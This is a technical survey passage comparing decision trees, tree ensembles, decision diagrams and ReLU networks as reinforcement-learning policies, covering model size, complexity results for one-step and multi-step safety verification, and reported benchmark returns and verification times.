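*Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (Panda, Genest and Easwaran, 2026, extended version) compares its trees with two kinds of axis-aligned tree. VIPER trains a tree to imitate a trained network, and ICCT trains a tree by gradient descent with an approximation at each split. The neural network in the comparison has about as many learned parameters as the trees. The table shows average returns over five training runs, where higher is better.

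| Task | Inputs | Leaves | Oblique tree | ICCT | VIPER | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 16 | 500 | 496 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 16 | -82.5 | -88.6 | -83.9 | -84 |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 32 | 252.5 | -85 | 86.7 | 245 |
| Zerglings | 32 | 64 | 15.5 | 9.4 | 10.6 | 10.5 |
| Lunar Lander, continuous actions | 8 | 16 | 282.5 | 255.6 | n/a | 276.1 |
| Bipedal Walker, continuous actions | 24 | 128 | 325.4 | 301.3 | n/a | 315.3 |

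Each leaf count is for a full tree at the chosen depth, except for ICCT's result on Bipedal Walker, which comes from a shallower tree with 64 leaves. Zerglings is a small StarCraft II combat task with 30 actions.

Oblique splits made little difference on the two easiest tasks and a large one on Lunar Lander with discrete actions. VIPER needs more than 1,300 leaves to exceed a return of 200 there, about 40 times as many as the oblique tree has. The gap in stored numbers is smaller. Each oblique split has eight weights and a threshold, so 31 splits take 279 numbers, while 1,299 axis-aligned splits take about 2,600. The larger tree is quicker to check, taking roughly 0.3 milliseconds against up to 128 milliseconds for the oblique tree, whose 32 leaves need up to four linear programs each because of the two yes/no inputs. Both times are negligible, so on this task the oblique tree's main benefit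 is that its 32 rules are easier for a person to read.

Oblique splits don't guarantee good results. DGT, another method for training oblique trees, uses approximate gradients and reached only 183.6 on Lunar Lander with the same 32 leaves. On Zerglings it scored 8.2, less than either axis-aligned method. Training also explains part of ICCT's weakness. In the 2024 experiments on Bipedal Walker, its return fell from 301 to 177 and 112 as the depth rose from 6 to 8, although a deeper tree can represent everything a shallower one can. Panda and colleagues' oblique trees stayed between 307 and 315 at all three depths.

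For continuous actions, each leaf holds one linear function of the inputs per action dimension, and axis-aligned trees come much closer to oblique ones. The results for ORCAID are consistent with this. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues trained a tree to imitate a neural network policy, fit linear functions at its leaves, and then merged neighbouring leaves that behaved alike. They tested it on nine control tasks with up to 17 inputs and six action dimensions, and averaged the results over nine runs per task.

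Ordinary axis-aligned trees with a constant action at each leaf were much larger than ORCAID's trees on every task except Half Cheetah, where they performed far worse. On some tasks they didn't reach 75% of the original policy's return. Cubist, which combines axis-aligned rules with linear functions, had returns close to ORCAID's on most tasks but always needed a larger model. This suggests that the linear functions produce much of the gain in return and that oblique splits mainly reduce model size.

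The size comparison probably favours ORCAID somewhat, because Lopez-Miguel and colleagues measure an axis-aligned tree as the number of inputs times the number of leaves, plus the depth of each leaf, although each split needs only one input and one threshold. ORCAID also takes longer to train, at about 30 minutes on Half Cheetah compared with 15 seconds for an ordinary tree.

On MountainCar, ORCAID reduced the policy to two rules that perform as well as the original network. The first applies if at least one of three oblique conditions holds, and it sets the acceleration to 0.8x + 0.4, where x is the scaled position. Otherwise, the second sets it to 0.6x - 0.5v - 0.9, where v is the scaled velocity. To check whether the acceleration can exceed a limit in a region, an engineer would solve four linear programs, one for each condition of the first rule and one for the second rule. Lopez-Miguel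 and colleagues list verifying such rules against formal requirements as future work.

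## How large a tree must be to match a network

On Lunar Lander, VIPER's axis-aligned trees needed about 40 times as many leaves as an oblique tree. For some rules, every axis-aligned tree is exponentially larger than a small network that computes the same rule, so a check that runs in time linear in the tree's size is little help.

### The staircase for the pole

The ideal rule for the pole is to push right when θ + ω is positive. An axis-aligned tree can approximate this diagonal boundary by dividing the range of ω into k equal bands and setting one threshold on θ in each band, where the boundary crosses the middle of the band. This tree has 2k leaves.

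Each band is 2/k high. The tree pushes the wrong way in two right-angled triangles per band, one on each side of the threshold, whose short sides have length 1/k. Their combined area is 1/k², so k bands misjudge an area of 1/k. The whole square has area 4, which gives

> misjudged share = 1/(4k).

| Bands | Leaves | Misjudged share of the square |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 8 | 6.25% |
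| 25 | 50 | 1% |
| 250 | 500 | 0.1% |

The first two rows are the four-leaf and eight-leaf trees from the section on single trees.

No axis-aligned tree with the same number of leaves does better. A box that contains a stretch of the boundary spanning a width ℓ in θ also contains the whole square around that stretch. The boundary cuts this square into two triangles of area ℓ²/2, and a leaf has only one action, so it is wrong on at least one of them. The widths of all the stretches add up to 2, so with n leaves the total error is smallest when every width is 2/n. The misjudged area is then 2/n, or 1/(2n) of the total area, so an error of 1% requires at least 50 leaves.

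A tree can pass a safety check with far fewer leaves than it needs to match the rule. A two-leaf tree that pushes left if θ ≤ 0.25 passes the check on Q, because θ is at least 0.3 there, but it differs from the rule on 27% of the square.

The staircase's mistakes are also mild, because a tree with k bands errs only at states where θ + ω is within 1/k of zero, and there the ideal rule is close to switching. But a well-balanced pole spends most of its time near that boundary, so the tree can err during a much larger share of operation than the share of the square where it errs.

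How much higher depends on the distribution of states. Bressan (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, proves that exactly one of three cases holds for any yes/no rule and any set of simple tests:

- Trees built from the tests can't approximate the rule to arbitrary accuracy.
- They can, but no bound on their depth in terms of the accuracy holds for every distribution of states.
- A single constant depth is enough for every distribution and every accuracy.

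The diagonal rule with axis-aligned splits is an example of the second case. Suppose m pairs of states lie along the boundary, with one state of each pair just above it and the other just below, and with much larger gaps between pairs. In any box, the numbers of states from the two sides then differ by at most one, so a tree with n leaves misjudges at least ½ - n/(4m) of the states. With 1,000 pairs, a tree with 100 leaves misjudges at least 47.5% of the states.

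### More inputs

The staircase needs many more leaves when the boundary combines more inputs. Suppose a policy has d inputs between -1 and 1 and should push right when their sum is positive. Cutting d - 1 of the inputs into k bands each gives k^(d-1) cells, and each cell needs up to two leaves. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/k, so halving it multiplies the number of leaves by about 2^(d-1).

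The two-input argument extends to a lower bound for d inputs. The boundary is now a flat surface, and each leaf contains a piece of it. For a piece of a given size, the leaf misjudges the least volume when the surface just cuts off a corner of its box, which follows from the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a standard result about volumes of convex sets. Adding up the corners shows that a tree with misjudged share ε has at least

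> (d - 1)! × p^d / (dε)^(d-1)

leaves, where p is the probability that d - 1 random numbers between -1 and 1 have a sum between -1 and 1. For two inputs p is 1, and the formula gives 1/(2ε) as before.

| Inputs | Minimum leaves for 5% error | Minimum leaves for 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 50 |
| 3 | 38 | 938 |
| 4 | 149 | 18,519 |
| 6 | 1,367 | 4.3 million |
| 10 | about 40,500 | 79 billion |

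Training data becomes an obstacle before checking time does. A program that processes ten million nodes per second can check the six-input tree with 4.3 million leaves in under a second, but training that tree requires at least 4.3 million labelled states, one per leaf. With ten inputs, the check would take about 4.4 hours, and the tree would fill 2.5 terabytes at 16 bytes per node.

The bound assumes that the rule weighs every input equally and that errors count equally everywhere. If the boundary depends on only two of six inputs, the tree needs no more leaves than it would for a two-input problem. If errors matter mainly in the states the agent visits, the tree can use small leaves there and large ones elsewhere.

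An ensemble of stumps avoids the exponential growth when the rule is a sum of separate terms, as it is here. Rounding each input to one of 40 steps takes 39 stumps, so six inputs take 234. The resulting ensemble gives the wrong action in about 1% of the states. Because the policy has only two actions, checking it on a box takes about as long as sorting the thresholds.

### Majority and parity

A finite decision tree can represent any function of 0/1 inputs without error, so the sizes of a tree and a network that compute the same function can be compared exactly. Two standard examples of such functions are majority, which is 1 when more than half of the inputs are 1, and parity, which is 1 when the number of ones is odd.

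**A decision tree that computes majority on 21 binary inputs needs at least 705,432 leaves.** The path to a "yes" leaf must fix at least 11 inputs to 1, because the answer must still be correct when all the free inputs are 0. If a state with exactly 11 ones reaches this leaf, its ones are exactly the inputs fixed to 1, so each "yes" leaf covers at most one such state. There are 352,716 states with exactly 11 ones, so the tree needs at least that many "yes" leaves. By symmetry, it needs at least as many "no" leaves for the states with exactly 11 zeros.

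A tree that reads the inputs in order and stops at the eleventh 1 or the eleventh 0 has exactly 705,432 leaves, so the bound is tight.

**A decision tree needs 2^d leaves to compute the parity of d binary inputs.** If a path skips an input, its leaf contains two states that differ only in that input. One has an odd number of ones and the other an even number, so the leaf is wrong for one of them. Every path must therefore test every input, and every leaf covers a single state. With 20 inputs, the tree has 1,048,576 leaves. Checking it means visiting one leaf per state, which takes as many checks as running a network on every state.

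Other models represent both rules compactly. A single oblique split, x₁ + … + x₂₁ > 10.5, computes majority, as does a vote of 21 stumps, one per input. An oblique tree can compute parity by comparing the number of ones with 0.5, 1.5 and so on. A ReLU network can divide the number of ones by 32 and apply the folding function from the section on checkable networks five times, which gives 1 for odd counts and 0 for even ones.

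A read-once decision diagram, in which no path tests an input twice, is also small for majority and parity. For majority it only has to track the number of ones and zeros read so far, and for parity only whether the number of ones is odd.

| Model | Majority, 21 inputs | Parity, 20 inputs | One-step check on a box of yes/no inputs (worst case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axis-aligned tree | 705,432 leaves | 1,048,576 leaves | linear |
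| Read-once diagram | 121 tests | 39 tests | linear |
| Ensemble of stumps | 21 stumps | impossible | polynomial |
| Oblique tree | 2 leaves | 21 leaves | NP-complete |
| ReLU network | 2 units | 10 units | NP-complete |

As the table shows, a read-once diagram is both small and fast to check on these two rules, so a fast check does not always require a large tree.

Ensembles of stumps cannot compute parity, and ensembles of deeper trees need a great many leaves to do so. Suppose an ensemble's total is positive exactly when the number of ones is odd. A leaf whose path leaves some input untested covers equally many odd and even states, so it adds the same amount to the sum of totals over odd states as to the sum over even states. If every path left an input untested, the two sums would be equal, which is impossible because the total is positive on every odd state and on no even state. At least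 one path must therefore test all the inputs.

Fixing some inputs at random turns this into a bound on size. Each input stays free with probability ½ and is otherwise set to 0 or 1 at random. The probability that a given leaf is still reachable and tests every free input is at most (¾)^d. If the ensemble has fewer than (4/3)^d leaves in total, then for some choice no such leaf exists, and the argument above rules out the ensemble. With 50 inputs, an ensemble needs at least about 1.8 million leaves, while a ReLU network needs 12 units.

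### How the classes compare in general

de Colnet and Marquis (2023), in *On Translations between ML Models for XAI Purposes*, compare classes of models by whether one can represent every function of another without growing more than polynomially. (XAI stands for explainable AI.) They use majority to prove that no such translation exists from random forests to single trees.

Boosted trees can in turn be exponentially smaller than random forests. De Colnet and Marquis give a function that boosted trees represent with a size of about n², where n sets the size of the problem, while every random forest for it needs a size of at least about 2^(n/2)/n^(5/2). The gap depends on tree weights with many digits. If each weight has a fixed number of bits, a forest can replace a tree of weight 1,000 with 1,000 copies. This increases the size by only a constant factor, but it is impractical.

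The study also shows that networks whose units output only 1 or -1 can represent trees and tree ensembles with at most a polynomial increase in size. However, some small networks of this kind have no equivalent tree ensemble of polynomial size. These results apply only to yes/no inputs.

### More compact models answer fewer questions quickly

Knowledge compilation is the study of translating logical formulas into forms that make later questions easy to answer. The translation may be slow, but it happens once, and the user can then ask many questions. Darwiche and Marquis rank these forms by compactness and by which questions can be answered in polynomial time. One form is at least as compact as another if it can represent everything the other can with at most polynomial growth in size.

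The table lists five forms, from most to least compact, and three questions about policies. "No" means that a polynomial-time algorithm would imply P = NP.

| Form | Does a violation exist? | How many violations are there? | Are two policies identical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit whose "and" gates combine parts with no shared inputs | yes | no | no |
| The same, with "or" gates whose alternatives exclude each other | yes | yes | unknown |
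| Read-once diagram | yes | yes | unknown |
| Read-once diagram with the same input order on every path | yes | yes | yes |
| List of all violating states | yes | yes | yes |

The first form allows a quick search for a violation because the parts of each "and" gate share no inputs, so the program can satisfy them separately. The overlap test for boxes works for the same reason.

More compact forms generally answer fewer questions quickly, but a less compact form doesn't always answer more of them quickly. A read-once diagram is less compact than the form above it, yet it answers none of the questions that Darwiche and Marquis consider any faster. They advise deciding first which questions and operations an application needs, then choosing the most compact form that supports them.

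The ranking doesn't include single trees, but a tree on yes/no inputs is a special case of a read-once diagram, so the same questions can be answered quickly for it. Some other questions are easier for trees. A program can check whether two trees with n₁ and n₂ leaves always choose the same action by going through the n₁ × n₂ pairs of leaves and looking for an overlapping pair with different actions. For two read-once diagrams, the only known polynomial-time test is randomized. Trees are also easy to combine, for example to find states where two policies both choose the forbidden action. No polynomial-time algorithm can do this for two read-once diagrams unless P = NP.

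Read-once diagrams can also help with continuous inputs if each node divides one input into several intervals, so that no path needs to test that input again. For the six-input sum rule, such a diagram rounds each of the first five inputs to one of 30 values, keeps only the running total, and then compares the last input with a threshold. It has 441 nodes and about 9,100 branches and misjudges about 1% of the states, whereas a tree needs at least 4.3 million leaves. However, scikit-learn and XGBoost produce trees, so an engineer would have to write a training method for the diagram.

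### Diagrams, weighted sums and networks

Barceló and colleagues compare three types of models with yes/no inputs: read-once diagrams, perceptrons (single weighted sums compared with a threshold), and ReLU networks. They call one type more interpretable than another for a given question if answering that question for the first type is in a lower complexity class.

| Question | Read-once diagram | Weighted sum | ReLU network |
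|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs alter the decision? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do the values of certain inputs guarantee it? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Do some k or fewer inputs guarantee it? | NP-complete | polynomial | complete for the level above NP |
| How many settings of the free inputs give a "yes"? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

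The second question is a form of the one-step check. Diagrams are easier than networks on all four questions, but neither diagrams nor weighted sums are always easier than the other.

The last row does not show a difference between weighted sums and networks. For a weighted sum, exact counting takes polynomial time if the weights are small whole numbers, and approximate counting takes polynomial time for any weights. For networks, exact counting stays #P-complete even with small weights, and under standard assumptions even a good approximation cannot be computed in polynomial time. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) reports a similar difference in how hard it is to determine how many inputs can change without altering the decision, which is easier for read-once diagrams and weighted sums than for networks.

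Barceló and colleagues show that finding a small change to the input that alters the decision is harder, in terms of parameterized complexity, for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. The result assumes that weights have few digits and that a certain hierarchy of complexity classes does not collapse.

These comparisons don't account for how much larger than a network a diagram or tree may have to be to compute the same function. Barceló and colleagues also say that they don't consider their definition of interpretability definitive.

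### Why there is no fast translation

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time program can turn every ReLU network on yes/no inputs into an equivalent axis-aligned tree. The tree such a program produced would have at most polynomially many leaves, because the program has to write each one down. The leaf-box algorithm could then check the tree in linear time, so the two steps together would solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

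Parity already rules out this program without any assumption, since the tree alone takes exponential time to write down. The hardness argument shows that translation is difficult even when a tiny tree exists. Take a network that chooses the forbidden action exactly when its input satisfies a given 3SAT formula. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the network is equivalent to a tree with a single leaf, so a program that quickly found a small tree whenever one existed would return a tree with no reachable forbidden leaf. If the formula is satisfiable, the program could never return such a tree, because it would not be equivalent to the network. The program would therefore decide 3SAT quickly.

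Unlimited translation time would not help either. Darwiche and Marquis cite a classical result that no form can represent every formula with polynomial size and also allow polynomial-time checks of whether the formula implies a given clause, unless NP is contained in P/poly. That class contains the problems that a polynomial-time program can solve with a short hint that depends only on the input's length. Most researchers consider this containment very unlikely, since it would collapse the polynomial hierarchy to its second level. For a policy on yes/no inputs, checking whether a formula implies a clause amounts to checking whether a box contains a violation. For example, the formula implies "X₁ or not X₂" exactly when no state with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 satisfies it. The limit therefore applies to any policy class with fast checks on boxes.

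Approximate translation is not subject to these results, but verifying the tree then guarantees nothing about the network. Suppose a network is built from a formula with 20 variables and exactly one satisfying assignment. A tree with one permitted leaf agrees with the network on all but one of the 1,048,576 states and passes every check, but the network has a violation in the remaining state. A proof about an approximate tree therefore covers the deployed policy only if that policy is the tree itself. Exact conversion to an oblique tree, as in Chang and colleagues' method, preserves the guarantee but can produce a very large tree.

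### How cheaply a network represents a tree

Translation in the other direction is easy. Barceló and colleagues prove that a ReLU network can simulate any circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates with at most polynomial growth. A tree on yes/no inputs needs only one hidden layer, with one unit per forbidden leaf. If the path to a leaf requires x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1, its unit is

> max(0, x₁ + (1 - x₂) + x₃ - 2),

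which is 1 if all three conditions hold and 0 otherwise. At most one of these units is positive for any state, so their sum is 1 exactly when the tree takes the forbidden action.

With continuous inputs, Panda and colleagues' construction from the previous section takes two ReLU units per split, apart from ties on the splits. A single box needs only two units per input. For Q, the score is

> s = -[max(0, 0.3 - θ) + max(0, θ - 0.6) + max(0, -0.2 - ω) + max(0, ω - 0.2)].

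The function s is 0 everywhere in the box Q and negative outside it, for example -0.1 at (0.7, 0.1). A policy that acts when s ≥ 0 therefore acts exactly on Q.

It is much harder for a network with one hidden layer to produce a score close to 1 inside the box and close to 0 outside. *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* (Kumar, 2026) studies this problem using Radon total variation, which corresponds to the smallest total weight that a network with one hidden layer, however wide, needs to represent a function. For a function of one input, this is essentially the sum of the sizes of all the changes in slope. A ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a width δ changes slope by 1/δ at each end, for a total of 2/δ. This total grows without limit as the ramp approaches a sudden jump.

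Kumar proves that the exact yes/no function of an axis-aligned region has infinite variation for any number of inputs. With two or more inputs, making each split gradual doesn't generally make the variation finite, because a unit in a single hidden layer bends along an entire line, such as θ = 0.3, while the side of a box is only a short piece of that line. Blurring the whole region with a Gaussian filter does make the variation finite, but Kumar's bound on it grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

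A policy normally needs only the correct decision, which is the easier goal. Kumar constructs a smooth score with finite variation that is at least 1 inside a given box and below 1 outside it. The score can also be made close to the yes/no function on average if few states lie near the sides of the box. The difference between a correct decision and an accurate score matters if an engineer reads the score as a confidence level or uses it as a safety margin, because two networks with identical decisions can have very different scores.

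A second hidden layer removes much of the difficulty because the network can then compute max(0, 1 + Ks), which is 1 throughout Q and 0 wherever s is -1/K or less. Increasing K makes the edge as sharp as desired. For a box with d inputs, this construction uses 2d + 1 units.

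## Policies that act many times in a row

A one-step check covers a single decision. Whether the pole eventually falls depends on a chain of decisions, each made in a state that the previous action helped to produce. The multi-step check asks:

> Given a policy, a model of the environment and a set of starting states, does some starting state lead to an unsafe state within t steps?

The model is a rule that gives the next state from the current state and action. Because the policy's output affects its next input, verifying a single tree is no longer guaranteed to take linear time.

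### Two steps with the pole

Suppose each push changes the pole's angular velocity by 0.3, and the new velocity then moves the angle. The model leaves out gravity to keep the arithmetic simple.

> Push right: ω′ = ω - 0.3. Push left: ω′ = ω + 0.3.  
> θ′ = θ + ½ω′

The pole starts anywhere in Q = [0.3, 0.6] × [-0.2, 0.2], and a state is unsafe if θ exceeds 0.7. The four-leaf tree from the section on single trees divides Q among leaf A, which pushes left, and leaves B and D, which push right. The first step turns each of these three boxes into a parallelogram, because θ′ depends on ω. At the second decision, the tree's threshold at θ = 0.5 cuts one of the parallelograms in two, so four paths occur:

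| Leaves visited | Extra condition on the starting state | Angle after two steps | Largest angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then D | none | θ + ω + 0.15 | 0.65 |
| B, then A | none | θ + ω - 0.15 | 0.45 |
| D, then A | θ + ½ω ≤ 0.65 | θ + ω - 0.15 | 0.60 |
| D, then B | θ + ½ω > 0.65 | θ + ω - 0.45 | 0.35 |

The largest angle after the first step is also 0.65, so the tree passes the two-step check, although it fails the one-step check on Q. With a limit of 0.6 it would fail the two-step check too, because from (0.5, 0) it pushes left and the pole leans by 0.65 one step later.

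The extra conditions are oblique. For example, the tree's split "θ′ ≤ 0.5" becomes θ + ½ω ≤ 0.65 when written in terms of the starting state. Two steps of an axis-aligned tree under a linear update therefore amount to one step of an oblique tree, and the verifier must solve a linear program for each path. The pieces stay boxes only in special cases, such as when the environment just adds a fixed amount to each input.

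A tree with n leaves has up to n^t paths through t steps. With 32 leaves, two steps need up to 1,024 linear programs, which take about a second at 1,000 per second. Four steps take up to about 17 minutes, and 50 steps have up to about 10⁷⁵ paths. For any fixed t, however, n^t is polynomial in n, so a tree with a linear update can still be verified in polynomial time over a few steps, whereas verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete even for one step.

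A verifier can avoid handling parallelograms by enclosing each one in a box, but the box includes states the pole can't reach. After the first step, the states moving from leaf D to leaf B cover an area of 0.0025. Enclosing everything that came from leaf D in a box and cutting that box at θ = 0.5 gives an area of 0.01, four times as large. These errors build up from step to step. Marzari and colleagues describe the same problem for neural policies: the enclosures become more conservative as the number of steps grows.

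### When the number of steps can grow

If the number of steps t isn't fixed, a small axis-aligned tree can check whether an assignment satisfies a 3SAT formula by acting repeatedly. Each variable has an input between 0 and 1, and a counter c starts at 1. At each step, the tree uses c to select a clause and tests that clause's three literals. If the clause is true, the action adds 1 to c. If it is false, the action sets c to 0, where it stays. After k steps, c equals k + 1 exactly when the starting state satisfies all k clauses.

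For the three-clause formula from the network proof, this takes 13 leaves and three steps. The environment only adds the action to the state. A decision diagram becomes hard to check when many paths lead to the same node, and here many paths lead to the same counter value.

The multi-step check is therefore NP-hard for single trees. It is also in NP if the update is linear and t is written in unary (as t marks), which makes the input at least as long as the run. The certificate is the list of leaves visited, which can be checked with one linear program.

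### Very long runs

Writing t in binary allows much longer runs, since a number with 64 binary digits can represent more than 10¹⁹ steps. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023) study this case in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, asking whether every starting state leads to a goal region within the time limit without entering an error region. They prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete with a time limit and undecidable without one.

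PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. It contains both NP and coNP, and most researchers believe it is larger than either. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class. A problem is undecidable if no program answers every instance correctly, even with unlimited time.

The theorem assumes a very simple environment in which each action adds a fixed vector to the state. In the continuous-time version, that vector is the constant rate at which the state changes until the next decision. The theorem also assumes that the tree is axis-aligned, that all numbers are rational, and that linear inequalities define the starting, goal and error regions.

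The proof of undecidability turns a two-counter machine into a tree. Such a machine has two whole-number counters and a program with four kinds of instruction: add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, jump to another line if a counter is zero, and stop. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops. The policy's three inputs are the two counters and the current line number. The tree finds the current line, tests a counter if the instruction requires it, and outputs the change to the inputs. For example, "line 4: if counter 1 is zero, jump to line 9" becomes a split with two leaves, one adding 5 to the line number and the other adding 1. A program with n lines needs at most 2n leaves. The program stops exactly when the line number reaches 0, which is the policy's goal.

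The PSPACE-hardness proof simulates a machine whose memory is limited to the length of its input. The policy has one input per memory cell, one for the machine's internal state and one for its position. The tree reads the state, the position and the symbol at that position, then outputs the machine's next move. Schilling and colleagues say that the tree's size grows with the sum of the numbers of states, cells and symbols, but it grows with their product. Their example has three states, three cells and four symbols, and its tree has 36 leaves. The size is polynomial either way, so the proof still works.

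Conversely, a program needs only polynomial memory to solve the time-limited problem. It guesses a starting state and simulates the run, storing only the current state and a step counter.

Both reductions use a single starting state. A one-step check from a single state is trivial because one can just run the policy, so the difficulty comes entirely from the length of the run. The undecidability proof shows that this difficulty remains even with few inputs, but the proof needs counters that can grow without limit. A real controller stores its state with limited range and precision, so it has finitely many states, and a program could in principle decide the question even when the run has no time limit.

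### Networks that feed on their own output

For ReLU networks, *Iterated Narrow Networks* by Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) gives a similar series of results. They study networks with four inputs, four outputs and at most four units per layer, where each output becomes the next input. Each network represents the policy and the environment together. For every Turing machine, the standard formal model of a computer, they construct such a network that simulates the machine when applied repeatedly.

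The network stores the machine's tape in the digits of a number. It writes the number in base 4, using the digit 1 for a zero on the tape and 3 for a one. Numbers whose first digit is 1 lie between ¼ and ½, and those whose first digit is 3 lie between ¾ and 1. The gap between these ranges allows a continuous function to read the digit:

> first digit = 1 + 8 max(0, x - ½) - 8 max(0, x - ¾)

The tape "0, 1" becomes x = 0.13 in base 4, or 7/16. Its first digit is 1, and 4x - 1 = ¾ represents the rest of the tape.

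Almost no point in a box encodes a tape this way, and a continuous function that maps every point of a box to a valid tape must map them all to the same tape. Bournez and colleagues therefore use the fourth number as a flag. It rises above zero when the machine reads a digit other than 1 or 3, and it never falls again. For example, x = ⅛ has the first digit 0, so the flag rises to ½. The target region requires the flag to be zero, so an invalid input can't produce a false "yes". The hardness results thus hold even when both the starting and the target region are boxes, the usual input to practical verifiers.

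Deciding whether the network can reach the target region is NP-complete if the step limit is written in unary, NEXP-complete if it is written in binary, and undecidable if there is no limit. NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP, is provably larger. Checking even a single pass through a network with at most four units per layer is NP-complete, because the number of layers can grow. Bournez and colleagues list width 2 as an open case.

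Their construction multiplies a number by 4 each time the machine moves along the tape, so it magnifies small differences between states. They expect the check to be easier for networks that never increase the distance between two inputs, but have not proved it.

### How much of the tree's advantage remains

The table compares a single axis-aligned tree with a ReLU network. The tree acts in an environment that adds a fixed vector for each action, and the network produces its own next input.

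| Number of steps | Single tree | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| One | linear time on a box | NP-complete |
| Any fixed number | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Limit written in unary | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Limit written in binary | PSPACE-complete | NEXP-complete |
| No limit | undecidable | undecidable |

The difference in the binary row comes from the different settings. In an environment that only adds, the numbers stay short, so a ReLU network that chooses from a fixed list of actions also stays within PSPACE. A tree with linear functions at its leaves can multiply by 4 and shift digits just as the network does, which makes it NEXP-hard to check. In the worst case, a single tree is therefore easier to check than a network only when the number of steps is fixed.

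An engineer can sometimes prove a policy safe without following the run. If a region R contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and no single step leads out of R, then the policy is safe forever. When R is a polytope and the update is linear, checking that no step of a tree policy leaves R takes one linear program for each pair of a leaf and an inequality that defines R. This takes polynomial time, however long the policy runs. For a ReLU network, the same check is coNP-complete in general.

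The hard part is then finding R, and some safe policies have no suitable polytope. If they all had one, a program could always decide whether a policy is safe by trying every polytope while simulating the policy, which is impossible because the problem is undecidable. Control engineers use barrier functions and Lyapunov functions for the same purpose. Marzari and colleagues point out that when these functions are learned networks, someone has to verify them too.

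### Trees in continuous time

Schilling and colleagues also built a verifier for continuous time, where a policy can look safe at every decision and still break a limit in between. The program encloses all the states that the system can reach and moves this set forward until the next decision. It then passes the set down the tree, splitting it only where it straddles a threshold and the leaves it reaches have different actions. They found that the number of splits affects the difficulty of verification more than the size of the tree does.

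The paper's largest tree, with 177 nodes, steers a quadrotor with six state variables through 30 decisions. The results table gives its verification time as 84 seconds, but the text gives 6.5 minutes. Earlier researchers had verified the neural network that this tree imitates, but they had to divide the starting region into 16 parts that took between 10 and 59 minutes each. The two verifications used different tools and policies, so comparing them can't show how much of the speedup comes from using a tree.

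The other trees had between five and nine nodes and took between 7 and 113 seconds. On one of these tasks, balancing a pole, the set of reachable states stopped growing, so the proof covers unlimited time. The program could not verify a harder version in which the pole starts out hanging down.

Trees also have a disadvantage here. A network that outputs a continuous force usually outputs similar forces in similar states, so nearby states stay close together. A tree can output very different actions on either side of a threshold, which spreads out the set of reachable states.

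### Ensembles in planning problems

In planning problems with finitely many states, a verifier can track sets of states instead of listing paths, as Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024) do in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*. A predicate is a yes-or-no statement about a state, such as "x ≥ 3", and states with the same answers to all the predicates form a group. The verifier links one group to another if the policy moves at least one state from the first into the second. If no chain of links leads from a starting group to an unsafe one, the policy is safe for any number of steps. If a chain exists but no real run follows it, the verifier adds predicates to split the groups further.

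Testing for a link is a one-step check with extra linear constraints. Jain and colleagues run it with Veritas, the ensemble search tool described earlier. Veritas accepts only boxes as regions, so they add trees that enforce the other constraints. Each added tree covers one combination of input values that breaks a constraint. For those values, it gives the action being tested such a large penalty that the action can't score highest. The number of added trees grows exponentially with the number of inputs in a constraint, but these constraints usually involve only a few inputs.

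One study trained ensembles of 5 to 30 trees, with depths of 4 to 15, to imitate neural policies for tasks such as stacking blocks, delivering packages and scheduling aircraft parts. The ensembles usually performed about as well as the networks and were nearly always faster to verify, often by orders of magnitude. Some took seconds to verify, while verification of the corresponding networks timed out after 12 hours. The study verified the networks with the solver Marabou and didn't test α,β-CROWN, so the gap may be smaller with newer tools.

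*Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, by Schubert and Höller (2026), describes a method that stores sets of states as read-once decision diagrams with the same input order on every path. The method encodes each whole-number input in bits. It computes all the successors of a set in one operation and repeats this until it finds an unsafe state or no new states appear. Storing each state only once, even when many search paths reach it, allows searches of 80 steps.

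Working out where the ensemble chooses each action is often the slowest part. The most successful version does this only for the states the search has just reached. Within limits of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory, it solved 27 of 30 benchmark policies, compared with 26 for predicate abstraction. Versions that precompute the policy for every state solved two more. The table shows some of the harder cases.

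| Task | Trees | Maximum depth | Search steps | Symbolic search | Predicate abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld 6, boosted | 20 | 8 | 80 | 138 seconds | 3,153 seconds |
| Blocksworld 6, random forest | 10 | 10 | 80 | 12 seconds | 2,118 seconds |
| Blocksworld 8, boosted | 30 | 8 | 79 | 1,459 seconds | 12,140 seconds |
| Beluga 6, random forest | 20 | 6 | 17 | 4 seconds | 26 seconds |
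| Transport, random forest | 20 | 15 | 60 | not solved | not solved |

The versions that precompute the policy solved the transport case in 3,472 to 8,688 seconds. One boosted ensemble of 20 trees for Blocksworld 8 remained unsolved by any method, but the symbolic search proved that the ensemble can't reach an unsafe state within 28 steps.

This kind of search needs finitely many states. To use it on the pole, an engineer would have to divide the angle and velocity into cells and let each cell lead to every cell that any of its states could reach. Otherwise a "safe" result would apply only to the simplified model.

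## Choosing a policy class from the measured evidence

The claim that tree policies are much faster to verify than networks comes largely from the 2018 experiments with VIPER, which trains a tree to imitate an expert. Later experiments focused more on how much return a tree loses, where return is the total reward a policy collects in an episode.

### The VIPER experiments

The main experiment in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* uses the Atari game Pong, where the return ranges from -21 to 21. The expert is a deep Q-network, which reads the screen and estimates the future reward of each action. The tree reads seven numbers extracted from the screen, such as the ball's position and velocity. The best tree has 769 nodes and, like the expert, averages 21 over 50 games.

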